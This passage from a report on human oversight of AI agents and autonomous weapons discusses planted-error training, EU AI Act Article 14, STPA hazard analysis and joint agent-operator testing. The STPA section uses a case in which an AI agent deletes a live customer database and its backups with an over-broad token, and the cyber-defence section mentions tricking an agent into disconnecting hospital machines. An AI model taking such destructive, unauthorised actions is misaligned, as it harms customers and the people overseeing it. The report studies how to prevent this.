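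The evidence for planting errors is indirect and comes from the vigilance experiments on rare targets and feedback. Planted errors may also make reviewers reject more sound requests, so the organisation should count those rejections as well as the planted errors caught. It also has to vary the errors, or staff will learn to recognise only the planted ones.

The gaps in the records of the F/A-18 shootdown and the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi show that records matter most after something has gone wrong. A log should record what the supervisor saw, which evidence they opened and how long they took, as well as the agent's actions.

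Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection and its reason, since a high approval rate alone is ambiguous.

Incident reports should also cover near misses, and they have to reach the people who face the same fault. The warning from Jordan about false Patriot tracks did not reach them. Staff are more likely to file such reports if they do not expect to be punished. The drawbacks are that the reports take time to read and that employees are closely monitored.

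### When nobody can wait

Most of these measures cost time. An office usually has it, but a crew defending a ship may not.

People can then control a weapon mainly by deciding when to switch on its automatic mode, what it may fire at, where, and for how long. According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way, against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. In almost all cases an operator watches and can intervene.

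The conditions for meaningful human control then apply mostly to the officer who sets the limits. That officer needs accurate information, time and competence before the attack begins. Narrower criteria for Patriot, for example, might have saved the Tornado without requiring the battery's crew to think faster. The operator on duty can still turn off the automatic mode when friendly aircraft are due or the display has been showing false tracks.

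Live cyber defence leaves more room for human oversight, because the defender can often start with a reversible step. Suppose an agent detects a laptop rapidly encrypting files on a company's shared drive. It could disconnect the laptop at once, since a false alarm would interrupt one employee's work for an hour. Shutting down a hospital's whole network could endanger patients, so a person should decide whether to do it. An attacker might try to trick the agent into disconnecting machines the hospital needs. The hospital can guard against this by exempting critical equipment and capping how many machines the agent may disconnect without approval.

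Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force should not create time pressure through its own choice of method and then use that pressure to excuse skipping checks. At Minab, delay might have reduced the campaign's surprise or momentum, but the school posed no imminent threat.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains one of the most detailed legal rules on human oversight. The rule applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products, so it usually wouldn't cover an ordinary coding agent. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes. The table compares the measures above with the rule's current text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

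| Measure | Nearest requirement in Article 14 |
|---|---|
| Fewer, weightier approval requests | None specific; oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context |
| Limits on scope, time and permissions | None specific; developers must build in oversight measures, specify measures for users, or both |
| Display of the system's state | People must be able to monitor the system, spot anomalies and interpret its output |
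| Independent check | Two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, with exceptions for policing and border control |
| Delay before irreversible acts | None |
| A working stop | A stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt |
| Practice with planted errors | None; people must be able to remain aware of automation bias |
| Logs and incident reports | None; other parts of the Act cover these |

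Article 14 names automation bias, which few laws do, and describes it as relying too much on a system's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise explains the term as overtrust in outputs. These descriptions fit a person who follows wrong advice better than they fit one who misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. The duty to let people detect anomalies may partly fill this gap.

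Awareness also has limited effects, since the lesson on automation bias in Skitka's second experiment reduced only errors of commission.

Article 14 places its duties on providers, the companies that develop the systems. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds that this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. If a bank gives each employee 400 loan decisions a day to review, they will review them poorly regardless of the developer's instructions. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no maximum workload.

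None of these duties applies yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

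Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly provided more time. Companies could use that time to test whether their overseers catch planted errors. They would learn more from this than from a manual that warns about automation bias.

### Looking for hazards before an accident

The measures so far respond to past accidents. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, is a method for finding dangers beforehand. It treats an accident as a loss of control over a process, which can happen even if every part works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) adapts the method to AI systems.

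The analysis has four steps, which the PocketOS case can illustrate:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is the customers' data. The hazard is a state that could lead to it, such as one token that can delete both the database and its backups.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The company instructs the agent, the agent uses the token to send commands to the hosting service, and reports come back.
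3. **List unsafe control actions.** An action can be unsafe because someone omits it, takes it when they should not, mistimes it, or stops it too early or too late. Here, the agent sends a delete command while the data are live.
4. **Explain how each could happen.** The people in charge might believe that the token covers only web domains, or the agent might mistake the live database for a test copy.

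The token works as issued and the hosting service carries out a valid command, so this explanation doesn't require any component to fail. The analysis therefore leads to structural changes, such as keeping the backups under a separate account.

Barrett and colleagues demonstrate their version on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They analyze a single simple control loop and leave teams of agents for later work. This shows that analysts can apply the method to AI, but not that the method prevents accidents. The results also depend on who draws the structure, since an analyst who didn't know what the token could do might have left out the hazard that mattered.

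### Testing agents together with their operators

A military agent can pass every technical test and still be impossible to supervise. Richard and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps reassigning tasks as the state of each unit changes. The system's speed determines how many proposals officers receive, so they have the least time for each one when the fighting is heaviest. In studies of people who supervise several remote vehicles or robots, the time available to intervene is one of the best predictors of how well they take over, often better than experience. Richard and colleagues make testing agents together with their operators a priority for future research.

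Such a test could give officers realistic options with planted faults, and vary the pace and the number of agents each officer supervises. The testers would count the faults caught and the sound options rejected. A convincing result takes many trials. A team that missed one fault in ten would still have about a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), so the testers would need to see at least 29 catches without a miss to be 95% confident that the team's true miss rate was below one in ten. If 2% of the options had faults, the team would have to review about 1,450 options to encounter that many.

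Sahoo's proposal focuses on whether the agent obeys. Before deployment, a large correction would have to produce at least 90% of the intended change in behaviour, and a moderate one at least 60%. During a mission, the system would send small, harmless corrections that look like ordinary orders, to check that the agent still responds. It would also use the lowest of six measures of control as the overall score, so that a good result on one could not hide a bad result on another. If the score fell below 0.6, the agents could take only reversible actions.

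The proposal lacks field evidence, and one of its six measures is weak because it treats any gap between the agent's beliefs and the operator's as a loss of control, whoever is right. On USS Vincennes, where the machine was right, the proper response to a low score would have been to read the altitude again. Sahoo wants agents to point out such disagreements and show their evidence, but they would normally have to defer to the operator. A test should therefore include cases where the agent is right and the officer has received false information.

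The results will also go out of date as the agent's memory grows and the officers who took the test move to other posts. Richard and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when test evidence expires and who is responsible for the uncertainty that remains.
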